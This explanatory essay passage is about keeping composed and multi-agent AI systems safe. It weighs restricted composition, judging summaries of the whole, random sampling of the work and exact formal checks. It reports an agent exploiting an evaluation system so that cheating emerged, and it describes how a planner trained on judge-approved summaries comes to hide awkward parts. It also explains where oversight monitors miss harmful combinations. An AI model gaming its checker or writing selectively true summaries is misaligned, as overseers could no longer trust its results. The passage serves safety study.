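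These failures are mostly lapses of attention and coordination, which is less alarming than a group pursuing a goal of its own. But they show that well-behaved agents can together behave badly in ordinary work, even without an adversary or an unusual search. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, concludes that the way agents are connected is the main determinant of safety. Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that this goes too far. Adding reviewers in three different arrangements did not reliably help, whereas changing what one agent was responsible for usually did.

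Many of the remedies that worked gave at least one agent a view of the whole task or a rule about the whole task, which supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis. These remedies were possible because the whole task was small enough for one agent to understand, unlike the task in Yudkowsky's example.

### When nobody can read the whole

To know that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, a reader only has to understand the statement and trust Lean, which checked the steps. Nobody has to read the written versions, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. A national policy or a business plan has no such statement. Its value depends on effects that no rule lists in advance, and it can achieve its stated aim while also doing something else. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves Rubik's cubes, and so passes every test on them, but also makes the computer's memory send out phone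 signals.

Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how a planner may join the parts. They note that forbidding one loop inside another would have ruled out the bad program in the restaurant example. But a planner could get around that rule with two separate loops, one that collects every guest's preferences into a list and another that books every restaurant on it. A limit on effects, such as a single booking per dinner, would work better. Spera's framework is more general. If developers can list every ability in a system and every rule for combining them, a fairly fast calculation finds everything the system could reach. Making such a list is realistic for a fixed set of software tools, but nobody has one for a model that can think of new combinations. A list short enough to be safe might also exclude the combinations that would have made the system superhuman.

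The size of the subtasks matters too. Mai and colleagues want each one to take roughly human-level intelligence to understand, because simpler subtasks leave the difficult logic to the step that combines them. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run used extremely simple subtasks, but it was safe to trust because people had supplied the strategy.

Their other proposal is to have the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole. This scales well, since a summary can be as short as the judge needs, but a true summary can leave out important differences. "Books a table that everyone likes" is true of both restaurant programs. If training rewards the planner for summaries the judge likes, it also selects for summaries that leave out the awkward parts. A separate model could write the summary, and people could read a random sample of the work behind it. Sampling is much better at finding bad parts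 than bad combinations. If 1% of 10,000 parts are bad, a sample of 300 will include at least one 95% of the time. But if the harm comes from two particular parts that look innocent separately, a sample of that size will include both only about once in 1,100 tries.

Exact checks are the strongest of the three responses where they apply, since their reliability does not fall as the work gets longer. They apply to proofs, to software with a precise specification, and to a few features of a plan, such as its budget, the accounts it may use and the number of bookings it makes. Someone has to think of each condition beforehand and state it correctly. Mathematicians found this hard with Erdős's questions, where most of the technically correct answers solved the wrong problem. The checking program also has to be secure against exploitation by the systems it checks. Import AI (2026) describes a group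 of Google DeepMind agents working on formal mathematics problems, one of which found an exploit in the evaluation system. Cheating emerged, and other agents later challenged it, both without outside intervention.
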